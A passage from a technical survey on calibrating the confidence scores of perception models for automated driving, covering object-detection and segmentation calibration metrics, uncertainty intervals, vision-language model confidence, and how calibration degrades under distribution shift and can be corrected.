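$$\mathrm{LRP}=\frac{N_{FP}+N_{FN}+\sum_{\text{correct boxes}}(1-\mathrm{IoU})}{N_{FP}+N_{FN}+N_{TP}}$$

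If the 45 correct boxes in the original example have an average IoU of 0.8, LRP is (5 + 55 + 9)/105, or 0.66. The 55 misses account for most of it. Even very accurate detectors miss many objects. Co-DETR was one of the most accurate detectors on COCO at the time, and after calibration it had a precision of 89.9 percent but found only 77.3 percent of the objects.

### Detection ECE

Detection ECE (D-ECE) is the expected calibration error with precision in place of accuracy. Küppers and colleagues bin detections by the position and size of the box as well as by its score. In their COCO experiments, R-FCN's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image. This is a problem for driving, because a pedestrian who steps into the road from the side often appears there first.

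They also extended Platt scaling, beta calibration and histogram binning to use the box's position and size. For the SSD detector, D-ECE over bins of score, width and height was 11.4 percent before calibration. Histogram binning on the score alone lowered it only to 10.7 percent, while beta calibration that also used width and height lowered it to 4.7 percent. Position helped less, since adding it to histogram binning for Faster R-CNN lowered the D-ECE over score and position only from 5.1 to 4.6 percent.

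Some of the remaining error may be noise. These measurements used eight intervals for each of three quantities, combined into 512 bins, and kept every bin with at least eight detections. In a bin with 20 detections and a true precision of 0.9, chance alone produces an average gap of about 5 percentage points between confidence and observed precision, even if the confidence is correct.

### Localisation-aware ECE

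D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap threshold like one that fits perfectly. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore require the score to match precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Their localisation-aware ECE, or LaECE, averages the gap over K classes:

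$$\mathrm{LaECE}=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{c,b}}{n_c}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_c(b)-\mathrm{precision}_c(b)\times\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}_c(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_c is the number of detections of class c, n_{c,b} is the number of those in bin b out of B, and conf_c(b) is their mean score. For the 50 pedestrian boxes, the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so a score of 0.9 has a gap of 0.18 even though its D-ECE is zero. Changing the score to 0.72 would remove this gap but raise the D-ECE to 0.18. A score calibrated for LaECE is no longer the probability that the detection is correct, since 0.72 could also come from boxes that are always correct but fit loosely. Weighing the risk of a false alarm requires that probability, but the combined score may be better for selecting the best-fitting boxes.

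Neither measure accounts for missed objects, and useless boxes can improve LaECE. Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel boxes with a score of zero to a detector's output. Because these boxes are always wrong, their zero scores are perfectly calibrated, so LaECE fell. The experiment is relevant because detectors often return many low-scoring boxes. One detector, ATSS, averaged 86.4 detections per COCO image, although the images contain an average of only 7.3 objects.

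To avoid this, Oksuz and colleagues chose a score threshold for each class that minimised LRP on validation images. They also tested calibration maps on driving images, using detectors trained on the nuImages data set and tested on BDD100K. Linear regression lowered the LaECE of Faster R-CNN from 26.5 to 9.8 percent and that of ATSS from 16.8 to 9.0 percent, but their LRP stayed at 73.5 and 70.6 percent. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), most of this Faster R-CNN's errors at its chosen threshold were missed objects, which can't be recovered by rescaling the scores of the remaining boxes.

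### Pitfalls in comparing detectors

Kuzucu and colleagues found that common evaluation practices made methods that calibrate a detector during training look better than they were. Many papers computed D-ECE only on detections scored above 0.3, but measured accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring detections per image. Cal-DETR, a training-time method, had the lowest D-ECE at the 0.3 threshold, but temperature scaling beat it at every other threshold tested.

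The choice of calibration data had a larger effect. Previous comparisons had fitted calibration maps for COCO detectors on a different data set, Objects365. An isotonic map fitted on Objects365 raised the D-ECE of the D-DETR detector from 12.8 to 14.2 percent, while one fitted on held-out COCO images lowered it to 1.3 percent. Cal-DETR had a D-ECE of 8.7 percent.

Poorly trained baselines caused another false result. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, earlier work had reported a D-ECE of 13.8 percent for D-DETR and 8.4 percent for Cal-DETR. Both detectors had been trained with settings designed for COCO, which has about 40 times as many training images. With longer training and larger images, the errors were 2.9 percent for D-DETR and 4.0 percent for Cal-DETR, so the ranking reversed.

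Kuzucu and colleagues advise against averaging D-ECE over several IoU thresholds, as some authors do. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If its score is p, the gaps at the two thresholds are 1 − p and p, which average 0.5 for any p. *Beyond Classification* (2023) instead examines calibration at different thresholds and object sizes, and finds that the measures give complementary information.

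Kuzucu and colleagues proposed LaECE₀, which requires the score to equal the average IoU and counts boxes that overlap no object as zero. A box with an IoU of 0.48 should then score about 0.48, whereas LaECE with a threshold of 0.5 counts it as wrong. For each class, they fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the IoU of held-out detections. These are their results for D-DETR on street scenes, in percent, with lower values being better:

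| Method | LaECE₀, ordinary | LRP, ordinary | LaECE₀, fog | LRP, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 20.3 | 57.2 | 18.5 | 69.4 |
| Cal-DETR | 21.3 | 56.9 | 20.0 | 71.0 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 57.2 | 11.3 | 69.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 69.5 |

Both maps halved the calibration error on ordinary images and did nearly as well on artificially foggy ones, but they did not recover the accuracy lost in fog. On ordinary images, isotonic regression reduced the average difference between a detection's score and its own IoU only from 26 to 24 percentage points, so, as with classifiers, the scores match much better on average than in individual cases.

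Isotonic regression also lowered the LaECE₀ of 14 COCO detectors, from a range of 10.6–34.4 percent to 6.7–8.9 percent. However, a calibration map must be fitted for the measure that matters. Platt scaling fitted for D-ECE lowered the D-ECE of D-DETR on COCO to 0.9 percent but raised its LaECE from 13.2 to 16.3 percent. Part of that increase may come from using one map for all classes, since LaECE measures calibration separately for each class.

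### Three-dimensional detection for driving

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied two 3D object detectors on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving scenes. One detector used six cameras and the other used LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A detection counted as correct if its centre was close enough to the object's true centre, so detections of small objects weren't marked wrong merely because the predicted box had little overlap with the true one.

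They fitted maps on 40 percent of the validation data and tested them on the rest. A single isotonic map for all classes lowered the camera detector's D-ECE from 8.6 to 7.5 percent, while a separate map for each class lowered it to 3.0 percent. The LiDAR detector's D-ECE fell from 15.5 to 9.9 percent with a single map and to 1.9 percent with separate maps. The measure gives rare and common classes equal weight, which favours separate maps because common classes dominate the fit of a single map. Equal weight is reasonable for a vehicle if the rare classes include vulnerable road users.

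Even after recalibration, the camera detector's confidence scores reflected location accuracy poorly. Beemelmanns and colleagues adapted LaECE by giving a correct detection a quality of 1 minus its distance error divided by 2 metres, so a detection that is 1 metre off gets 0.5. Separate isotonic maps lowered the detector's LaECE only from 27.2 to 22.9 percent.

An ensemble of six detectors had a D-ECE of 9.1 percent, no better than a single detector, and was less accurate. Combining the detectors' outputs requires deciding which boxes refer to the same object, and the clustering step that did this often merged the boxes of neighbouring traffic cones or barriers.

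### Segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel. Unlike the patches with regional competency scores in the previous section, each pixel therefore has a label that can be right or wrong. As with a classifier, pixel-wise calibration requires that a fraction s of all pixels with score s have the correct label. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) extends D-ECE to this task and to instance segmentation, which marks the pixels of each object separately.

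Because most pixels are easy, the ECE over all pixels can hide poor calibration at object boundaries. Suppose 95 percent of the pixels lie inside large areas such as road and sky, where the score and the accuracy are both 0.99. The other 5 percent lie at object boundaries, where the score is 0.9 but the accuracy is 0.6. The ECE over all pixels is only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, although the gap at the boundaries is 0.3.

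The overall ECE can even be zero despite this error. This happens if every pixel scores 0.95 and the accuracy is 0.968 in the large areas, 0.6 at the boundaries and 0.95 overall. A separate curve for pixels within a few pixels of an annotated boundary would reveal the error.

Small objects have the same problem. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall covers 0.06 percent of a 1920 × 1080 image. If the model labels the whole pedestrian "road" with a score of 1, ECE rises by at most 0.0006. The pixel count also overstates the evidence, because errors in neighbouring pixels tend to occur together, as they do in successive video frames.

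In instance segmentation, calibration can be checked using one confidence score per object. Kuzucu and colleagues compared this score with the IoU between the predicted and annotated masks on LVIS, a data set with about 1,000 classes, many of them rare. Isotonic regression lowered the calibration error (LaECE₀) of Mask R-CNN only from 25.5 to 17.6 percent. This measure gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as a nearby one, but it omits objects for which the network returned no mask.

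### Intervals for distances and box coordinates

A distance estimate is almost never exactly right, so it needs an interval instead of a probability of being correct. If I_p(X) is the interval that a model gives for input X at level p, its intervals are calibrated if

$$P\bigl(Y\in I_p(X)\bigr)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where Y is the true value. For example, the 90 percent intervals should contain the true distance 90 percent of the time.

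Suppose a model estimates that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the error follows a normal distribution, the 90 percent interval is 20 ± 1.645 × 0.5, or about 19.2 to 20.8 metres. But if the errors of such estimates have a standard deviation of 1 metre, these intervals contain the true distance only 59 percent of the time. Doubling the predicted standard deviation calibrates the intervals without changing the distance estimates.

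The miscalibration area is the average gap between the stated level and the observed coverage across all levels, which is 0.2 in this example. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained their camera detector to predict a standard deviation for each coordinate. The detector's miscalibration area was 4.4 percent for position and 11.4 percent for orientation. Rescaling the uncertainties separately for each class lowered these to 1.7 and 8.1 percent.

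Intervals can be calibrated without distinguishing good estimates from bad ones. A rule that set uncertainty using only the object's class and distance reached a miscalibration area of 2.4 percent for position, not much worse than the detector's own rescaled estimates. The area also covers only detections that matched an object, so it doesn't measure missed objects or false alarms.

Calibrating each coordinate separately doesn't calibrate the whole box. If the errors in a box's four coordinates are independent, four 90 percent intervals all contain the true values only 66 percent of the time. *Calibrating Uncertainties in Object Localization Task* (2018) found the uncertainties of box coordinates misleading before calibration and left dependence between coordinates for later work. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2023) found miscalibrated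 coordinate uncertainties on two driving data sets and reduced the calibration error up to fifteenfold. The predicted uncertainty also correlated with occlusion, distance and image quality, so it contained information about which boxes were likely to be inaccurate.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. It can be used as a perception model by asking it, for example, whether there is a pedestrian on the road. If it answers "no" when a pedestrian is there, the miss counts as a wrong answer and affects the calibration curve, unlike a detector's miss. The curve still excludes missed objects that nobody asked about.

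A vision-language model can provide two kinds of confidence score. Token probability comes from the softmax scores of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. An answer with several tokens has no single obvious token probability, because there are different ways to combine the scores. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their product is 0.54 and their mean is 0.75. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies of language models disagree on whether token probability or stated confidence is better, and shows that the result can depend on how one measures them, even for the same answers.

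Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two scores on 100 photographs of food, with four possible answers for each. The photographs were shown clean and with six kinds of degradation at three strengths. These are some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, using the mean token probability:

| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
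|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderately dark | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Very dark | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, so it was close to the accuracy on most images but of little use for finding errors. Token probability ranked answers much better except on very dark images, where both scores stayed high while accuracy fell sharply. ECE on those images was 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for token probability, versus about 0.02 to 0.12 in most other conditions.

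The AUROC of 0.92 on clean images is weak evidence because it rests on one error in 100 images. It shows only that this wrong answer had a lower token probability than 92 percent of the correct ones. The rows for glare, blur and moderate darkness are better evidence, with about 7 to 13 errors each. Ferdous also used only one prompt for stated confidence, and a different prompt might produce more varied numbers. A second model, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only one of five trial attempts. Its token probabilities tended to rank correct answers above wrong ones in every condition, but in several the result was indistinguishable from chance.

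Larger models can also be overconfident. Ferdous cites a 2025 study in which Borszukovszki and colleagues found that the stated confidence of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus remained too high on corrupted images. The researchers couldn't compare stated confidence with token probabilities because the probabilities were not available for these models.

Training can target stated confidence directly. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for its visual perception and its reasoning, then combines them with the harmonic mean. A visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give 0.45, so low visual confidence lowers the result even when reasoning confidence is high.

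*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model's stated confidence depends on its written description and reasoning. Varying parts of this text barely changed the distribution of visual confidence in about 64 to 73 percent of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, and in about 70 to 79 percent for the version trained with VL-Calibration. The stated confidence might still depend on the image, but it is often not an assessment of the observations the model has just written down.

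## How calibration fails when deployment data differ

Scores that match the accuracy on test images can be wrong on the road even if nobody changes the model. In the day and night example, the classifier is right on 99 percent of the daytime images scored 0.9 and on 81 percent of the night images, and the calibration data contain equal numbers of both. If the vehicle then drives mostly at night, so that 90 percent of the images with this score are night scenes, their accuracy is

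$$0.1\times0.99+0.9\times0.81=0.828$$

A thousand images scored 0.9 now contain 172 wrong labels instead of 100. If 90 percent of the images came from daytime driving, accuracy at that score would be 97.2 percent, so the score would be too low.

### When a change in inputs does no harm

The accuracy at a score s is the average, over all images with that score, of Q, the chance that an image's label is correct given everything in the image. In deployment some of these images become more common and others rarer. Let w be an image's share in deployment divided by its share in the calibration data, counting only images with score s. In the example, w is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for night images and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for daytime images. Weighting by w gives the new accuracy:

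$$a_{\text{dep}}(s)=E_{\text{cal}}[\,wQ\mid S=s\,]$$

The weights average 1, so the change in accuracy is the covariance of w and Q among calibration images with that score:

$$a_{\text{dep}}(s)-a_{\text{cal}}(s)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{cal}}(w,Q\mid S=s)$$

For the vehicle this is ½ × 0.8 × (−0.09) + ½ × (−0.8) × 0.09 = −0.072, the drop from 0.900 to 0.828.

If all images with the same score have the same chance of success, Q is constant at each score (zero grouping loss) and the covariance is zero for any new mix. If Q varies at some score, some mixes will change the accuracy at that score, such as one with more low-Q images. A particular change can still be harmless if it is unrelated to Q, such as a move to a city with differently coloured houses.

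A small grouping loss on the calibration data offers little protection against miscalibration in deployment, because rare conditions hardly affect the loss. Suppose 1 percent of the images scored 0.9 show fog, and the model is right on 40 percent of those and 90.5 percent of the rest. The grouping loss at that score is only 0.0025. If half the images with that score in deployment show fog, accuracy at that score falls to 65 percent.

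ECE can change even when the accuracy at every score stays the same, because it weights each bin's gap by the number of predictions in the bin. In the earlier table of 1,000 images, the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has the largest gap, 0.10, and holds a tenth of the images. If haze raised that share to half without changing the accuracy in any bin, ECE would rise from 0.061 to 0.078.

### Four kinds of shift

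More night driving is an example of covariate shift, in which some kinds of image become more common but the right label for a given image stays the same. Shifts toward darkness, fog and blur tend to increase the share of images with a low chance of success, which pulls the curve below the diagonal. The formula above also requires every kind of deployment image to occur in the calibration data. If the calibration set has no foggy images, for example, no weighting can recover the accuracy in fog. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, lists this requirement among the conditions for estimating errors in deployment from reweighted calibration data.

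A change in class frequencies, called label shift, affects each label differently. Suppose a classifier chooses between "person" and "no person", and half the calibration images show a person. Both labels are calibrated, so at a score of 0.8 the odds that a label is right are 4 to 1. On the road, only one image in 20 shows a person. If images of each class look the same as before, then by Bayes' rule the odds for "person" are divided by 19 and those for "no person" are multiplied by 19. A "person" label scored 0.8 is then right 17 percent of the time, and a "no person" label with the same score is right 98.7 percent of the time.

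The top-label curve may not show this. If the classifier gave each of the two labels a score of 0.8 equally often on the calibration set, the pooled accuracy of predictions scored 0.8 is still exactly 80 percent on the road, because "no person" labels now make up most of those predictions. Detecting the problem requires a separate curve for each label.

The relationship between images and labels can also change, which many authors call concept shift. Suppose one in ten images that a model classifies as "person" with a score of 0.9 shows a rider on a horse. The old annotation rule counts riders as persons, so the model is correct on all of these images. A new rule counts riders as animals, and the accuracy at that point on the calibration curve drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The images and scores are the same, so nobody can detect this change by monitoring them.

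*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a related difference, between data sets with one label per image and data sets that record how a group of people labelled each image. Suppose annotators split 7 to 3 on every image scored 0.95 and the classifier always picks the majority label. The score is slightly too low if the majority label counts as correct, because accuracy is then 100 percent, but far too high if a randomly chosen annotator's label counts as correct, because accuracy is then 70 percent.

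Finally, deployment can bring classes that the model has no label for, such as a newly introduced road sign. Every prediction on such an image is wrong. If they make up a share ν of the images with score s, the accuracy there is

$$a_{\text{dep}}(s)=(1-\nu)\,a_{\text{cal}}(s)$$

With ν = 0.1, labels scored 0.9 are right 81 percent of the time. The curve drops most at the scores that unknown objects tend to receive, which are often high.

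A point below the diagonal doesn't show which kind of change caused it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats the kinds of shift as separate hypotheses and does not conclude that the relation between input and label has changed just because a correction for changed inputs failed. Real data often combine several changes. In the chest X-rays that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the scanner, the patient population and the share of diseased patients all differ between the original and the shifted images.

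### Ovadia and colleagues' comparison of 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large study of confidence scores under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also tested models for handwritten digits, news texts, advertising clicks and DNA sequences. For the click data, they simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values.

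They fitted the temperature on unshifted data, as a developer would before deployment, and used ten networks in the ensemble. The table gives the median and upper quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) over the shifted versions of each data set.

| Scores | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Clicks, median | Clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
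| Softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling still beat the plain softmax score, but its ECE was 0.18 or more in the worst quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. On the click data, temperature scaling was worse than leaving the scores unscaled, and its median Brier score was also slightly worse, at 0.391 against 0.385. Ensembles performed best on images under shift. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong shift, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come from their larger total size.

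Results on ordinary test images were a poor guide to results under shift. A network that learned a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values had the lowest accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits, but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. The method was hard to get working on larger data sets and networks, so it was not a general solution.

The study also tested models on classes that were not in their training data. Most of the digit classifiers gave high scores to images from a data set that contained no digits. In the DNA experiment, the models were trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on data that also included 60 unknown classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the predictions with scores of 0.9 or higher were correct.

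### Networks that start out underconfident

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. But the newest networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary images. Temperature scaling largely corrected this.

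To test calibration under shift, they used ImageNet images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also used ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, and ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 unaltered photographs that are unusually hard to classify. They fitted every calibration map on ordinary ImageNet images.

Before any correction, the ECE of the three older networks rose with the severity of the corruption, as Ovadia and colleagues also found. The ECE of the three newer networks fell, even though their accuracy fell too. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The newer networks were underconfident, and shift partly cancelled this because it generally raises scores relative to accuracy.

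The calibration maps had already removed that underconfidence, so nothing was left to cancel. At the two highest corruption levels, all four maps tested gave EVA a higher ECE than its uncorrected scores had. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5.

A map that corrects underconfidence on ordinary images can cause overconfidence when conditions change. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives every ordinary image a score of 0.77 and is right on 86 percent of them. A temperature of 0.67 raises the score to 0.86, which matches the accuracy. In fog, the raw score falls to 0.70 and the accuracy to 70 percent. The raw score is now correct, but the map raises it to 0.78.

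More generally, let u be the amount by which accuracy exceeds the average score on ordinary images, and let δ be the amount by which the shift raises the score relative to accuracy. The gap under shift is |δ − u| without the map and roughly δ with it, so the map widens the gap when δ is greater than u/2. This is approximate because temperature scaling changes some scores more than others.

It fits the results for ConvNeXt, whose ECE of 0.094 on ordinary images implies that u is about 0.09. The newer networks' ECE fell by at most 0.037 on ImageNet-V2, which suggests that δ was less than half of u, and the maps still improved ConvNeXt's calibration there. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the maps raised ConvNeXt's ECE above its uncorrected value. EVA's calibration was worse with the maps than without them, even on ImageNet-V2.

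If a network was originally overconfident by u, its gap under shift is u + δ without the map and about δ with it. The map should therefore keep helping as long as the shift raises scores relative to accuracy. This fits the older ResNet and vision transformer, which improved on both sets of photographs. The click model of Ovadia and colleagues would fit too if it was underconfident before temperature scaling.

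A network can still be a better choice than others even if calibration makes its confidence scores less reliable. Under severe shift, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones, even after calibration. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple map such as temperature scaling, though their results on ImageNet-A show that the map can make calibration worse.

Their medical results limit the finding further. They fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, a vision transformer and BEiT on four medical data sets, then tested the networks on one of these sets, which has 10,015 images of skin lesions, under 15 kinds of corruption. Some corruptions were specific to the field, such as black corners or characters in the picture. ECE rose along with the classification error for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt's remained the lowest.

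Hekler and colleagues infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar photographs, not from the design of the networks. They didn't vary the training data and the design separately, so this remains a hypothesis. A vehicle's camera model may not behave like ConvNeXt on ImageNet.

### Satellite images under cloud

A study of satellite images gives reason to doubt that training on similar data is enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared eight networks trained on satellite or aerial images with seven trained on ordinary photographs and one with random filters. They left these networks, called encoders, unchanged and trained only a final layer for each of four classification tasks. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity, but fitted each temperature on 400 clean images.

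| Encoders trained on | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud level 1 | ECE, cloud level 3 | ECE, cloud level 3, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

On clean images, the two groups were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. At level 3, the average accuracy of all 16 encoders fell from 84 to 34 percent, and nearly all of them were overconfident. Temperature scaling made almost no difference on average. The scores were already nearly calibrated on clean images, so the calibration set contained little error to correct and no sign of the much larger error at level 3. Level 3 is severe, but even level 1, with clouds over about a fifth of the pixels, more than doubled the ECE.

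The averages hide large effects in both directions. The two encoders with the highest clean ECE were Prithvi and Swin-Tiny, at 0.062 and 0.064. At cloud level 3, temperature scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066 but raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069. Without any calibration map, Swin-Tiny's ECE at that level was 0.09, the lowest of all 16 encoders. Prithvi was probably overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny underconfident, as in the comparison by Hekler and colleagues.

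Ensembles helped less than in the study by Ovadia and colleagues. An ensemble of five lowered the ECE at cloud level 3 by an average of about 0.04 for the satellite group and 0.01 for the other group, based on the changes reported for each encoder. The benefit was probably smaller because the ensemble's members shared one encoder and differed only in the final layer, while Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks. For Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE at level 3 but raised it at level 5.

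Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, which averages the predictions of a range of functions that fit the training data. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The new model was also harder to train, and their first version gave unstable results. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the deployed system will encounter heavy cloud.

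The scores also became worse at ranking predictions. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. Under strong corruption this gain almost disappeared, and the excess AURC rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3. Applying a strictly increasing map to the top score could not have fixed this, because it would have left the ranking unchanged.

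Lehmann and colleagues suggest a cause. When they corrupted an image, the internal representations of the satellite encoders changed less than those of the other group, so the scores may have stayed high while accuracy fell. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders. One of them, Panopticon, made the fewest confident errors even though its representations changed little. The two groups also differ in network design and size, so the training images may not be the cause of the difference.

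Developers also cannot avoid the problem by choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images. The rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE at cloud level 3 was only 0.07. However, the clouds were artificial, and all encoders were frozen, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

### Mismatches that are easy to miss

Fog and cloud are visible, but other differences between calibration and deployment data come from how developers prepare the data or maintain the system. These may go unnoticed until someone labels deployment data.

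The calibration set may contain training images, on which the model makes fewer mistakes at the same scores. Suppose labels scored 0.95 are right 99 percent of the time on training images and 88 percent of the time on new ones. A calibration map fitted on the training images turns 0.95 into 0.99, which widens the gap between score and accuracy on new images from 0.07 to 0.11. This overlap can arise when a team chooses its settings and then retrains on the training and validation images together. Lehmann and colleagues retrained this way, but first set aside the 400 images for fitting the temperature. Hekler and colleagues guarded against a similar overlap by removing the calibration images from every corrupted test set, since a blurred copy of a calibration image is not a new image.

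Filtering can change the accuracy at a given score without altering any image. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images scored 0.9. The annotators discard 80 images as too unclear to label, including 50 that the classifier got wrong. It is then right on 870 of the remaining 920, so a calibration map fitted to those images turns 0.9 into about 0.95. The vehicle can't discard unclear images, so the classifier is still right on only 90 percent of the images it scores 0.9.

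ImageNet-A was filtered in the opposite direction, by selecting photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassify. Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on it, including ResNet-50, whose poor calibration there is partly a result of this selection. A calibration map fitted on such images would make ResNet-50's scores far too low for ordinary photographs.

Balanced sampling is a milder form of selection. Developers often collect equal numbers of images per class so that they have enough images of the rare classes for evaluation. The "person" and "no person" classifier above is an example of how much this can distort the scores.

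A new camera can change the images even when the scenes stay the same. Roschewitz and colleagues chose medical data sets with such changes, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples prepared with different staining protocols. In object detection, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted an isotonic map on photographs from a different data set, and it made a detector's calibration measurably worse.

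Preprocessing can add to the difference. Many models subtract the average pixel value of the training images and divide by their standard deviation. If these are 100 and 50, and a new camera records everything 25 units brighter, every input to the network rises by 0.5. To include this effect, Lehmann and colleagues corrupted the images before normalising them with statistics from clean data, as would happen in deployment. They didn't measure how much of the calibration error it caused. A different image size, compression level or order of colour channels can cause a similar mismatch.

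A model update can also make a calibration map wrong, and the error can be roughly estimated from the networks tested by Hekler and colleagues. Their older vision transformer was overconfident, with an accuracy of 81.8 percent and an ECE of 0.038, so its map has to lower the average score by about 0.04. ConvNeXt's average score is already about 0.09 too low. If a team replaced the transformer with ConvNeXt and kept the old map, the average score would be about 0.13 too low, even though ConvNeXt is more accurate.

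## Recalibrating for deployment conditions

How well a team can correct confidence scores for use on the road depends on what data it can collect there. If it has labelled deployment images, it can measure the calibration error directly, whereas unlabelled images let it measure only how the inputs have changed. A team with neither has to prepare for conditions it hasn't seen.

### Labelled deployment images

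Suppose a team randomly selects 200 deployment images that the classifier scored near 0.9, labels them, and finds that the classifier is right on 166, or 83 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about plus or minus 5 percentage points, so the team can reject an accuracy of 90 percent. If the accuracy really were 90 percent, a result this low would occur about once in 600 samples.

These images don't measure accuracy at other scores. As a first correction that needs few labels, the team can keep the shape of the old calibration map and shift all its log-odds by the same amount. Lowering them by 0.61 turns 0.9 into 0.83 and 0.7 into 0.56. The team can check the 0.56 by labelling images with scores near 0.7. With many more labels, it can refit the whole map. The labelled images must be a random sample from deployment, since frames that drivers reported after a near miss contain too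 many errors.

### Importance weighting

With only unlabelled deployment images, a team can reweight the labelled calibration images so that they resemble deployment. The weight of an image x is its probability density in deployment divided by its density in the calibration data:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

The team then fits the map g by minimising the weighted loss Σ w(x_i) ℓ(g(s_i), y_i) over the calibration images. This works under covariate shift because multiplying by w turns an average over calibration images into an average over deployment images.

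Nobody knows these densities for camera images, but a second classifier can estimate their ratio. The team trains it to tell calibration images from deployment images. If d(x) is its calibrated probability that x comes from deployment, and there are n_cal calibration and n_dep deployment images, then

$$w(x)=\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{cal}}}{n_{\text{dep}}}$$

For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 calibration images and 900 of 1,000 deployment images come from night drives. A classifier that distinguishes images only by time of day gives each night image a d of 900/1,400, or 0.643. The resulting weight is 1.8, the same as in the previous section.

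Large weights make the result unreliable. If fog appears in 10 of the 1,000 calibration images but in half of the deployment images, each foggy calibration image gets a weight of 50. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted set is then only about as informative as 40 equally weighted images.

If the calibration set has no foggy images, weighting cannot correct for fog. In the earlier fog example, accuracy falls to about 65 percent when half the deployment images show fog, but a weighted calibration set of clear images still gives an estimate of 90.5 percent. The average weight is a warning sign because it should be 1 but is 0.5 here, the share of deployment images that the calibration set covers.

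The opposite problem occurs when the second classifier picks up differences that don't affect the perception model's accuracy. For example, a slightly different tint from a new camera may let it separate the two sets perfectly, which drives all the weights towards zero.

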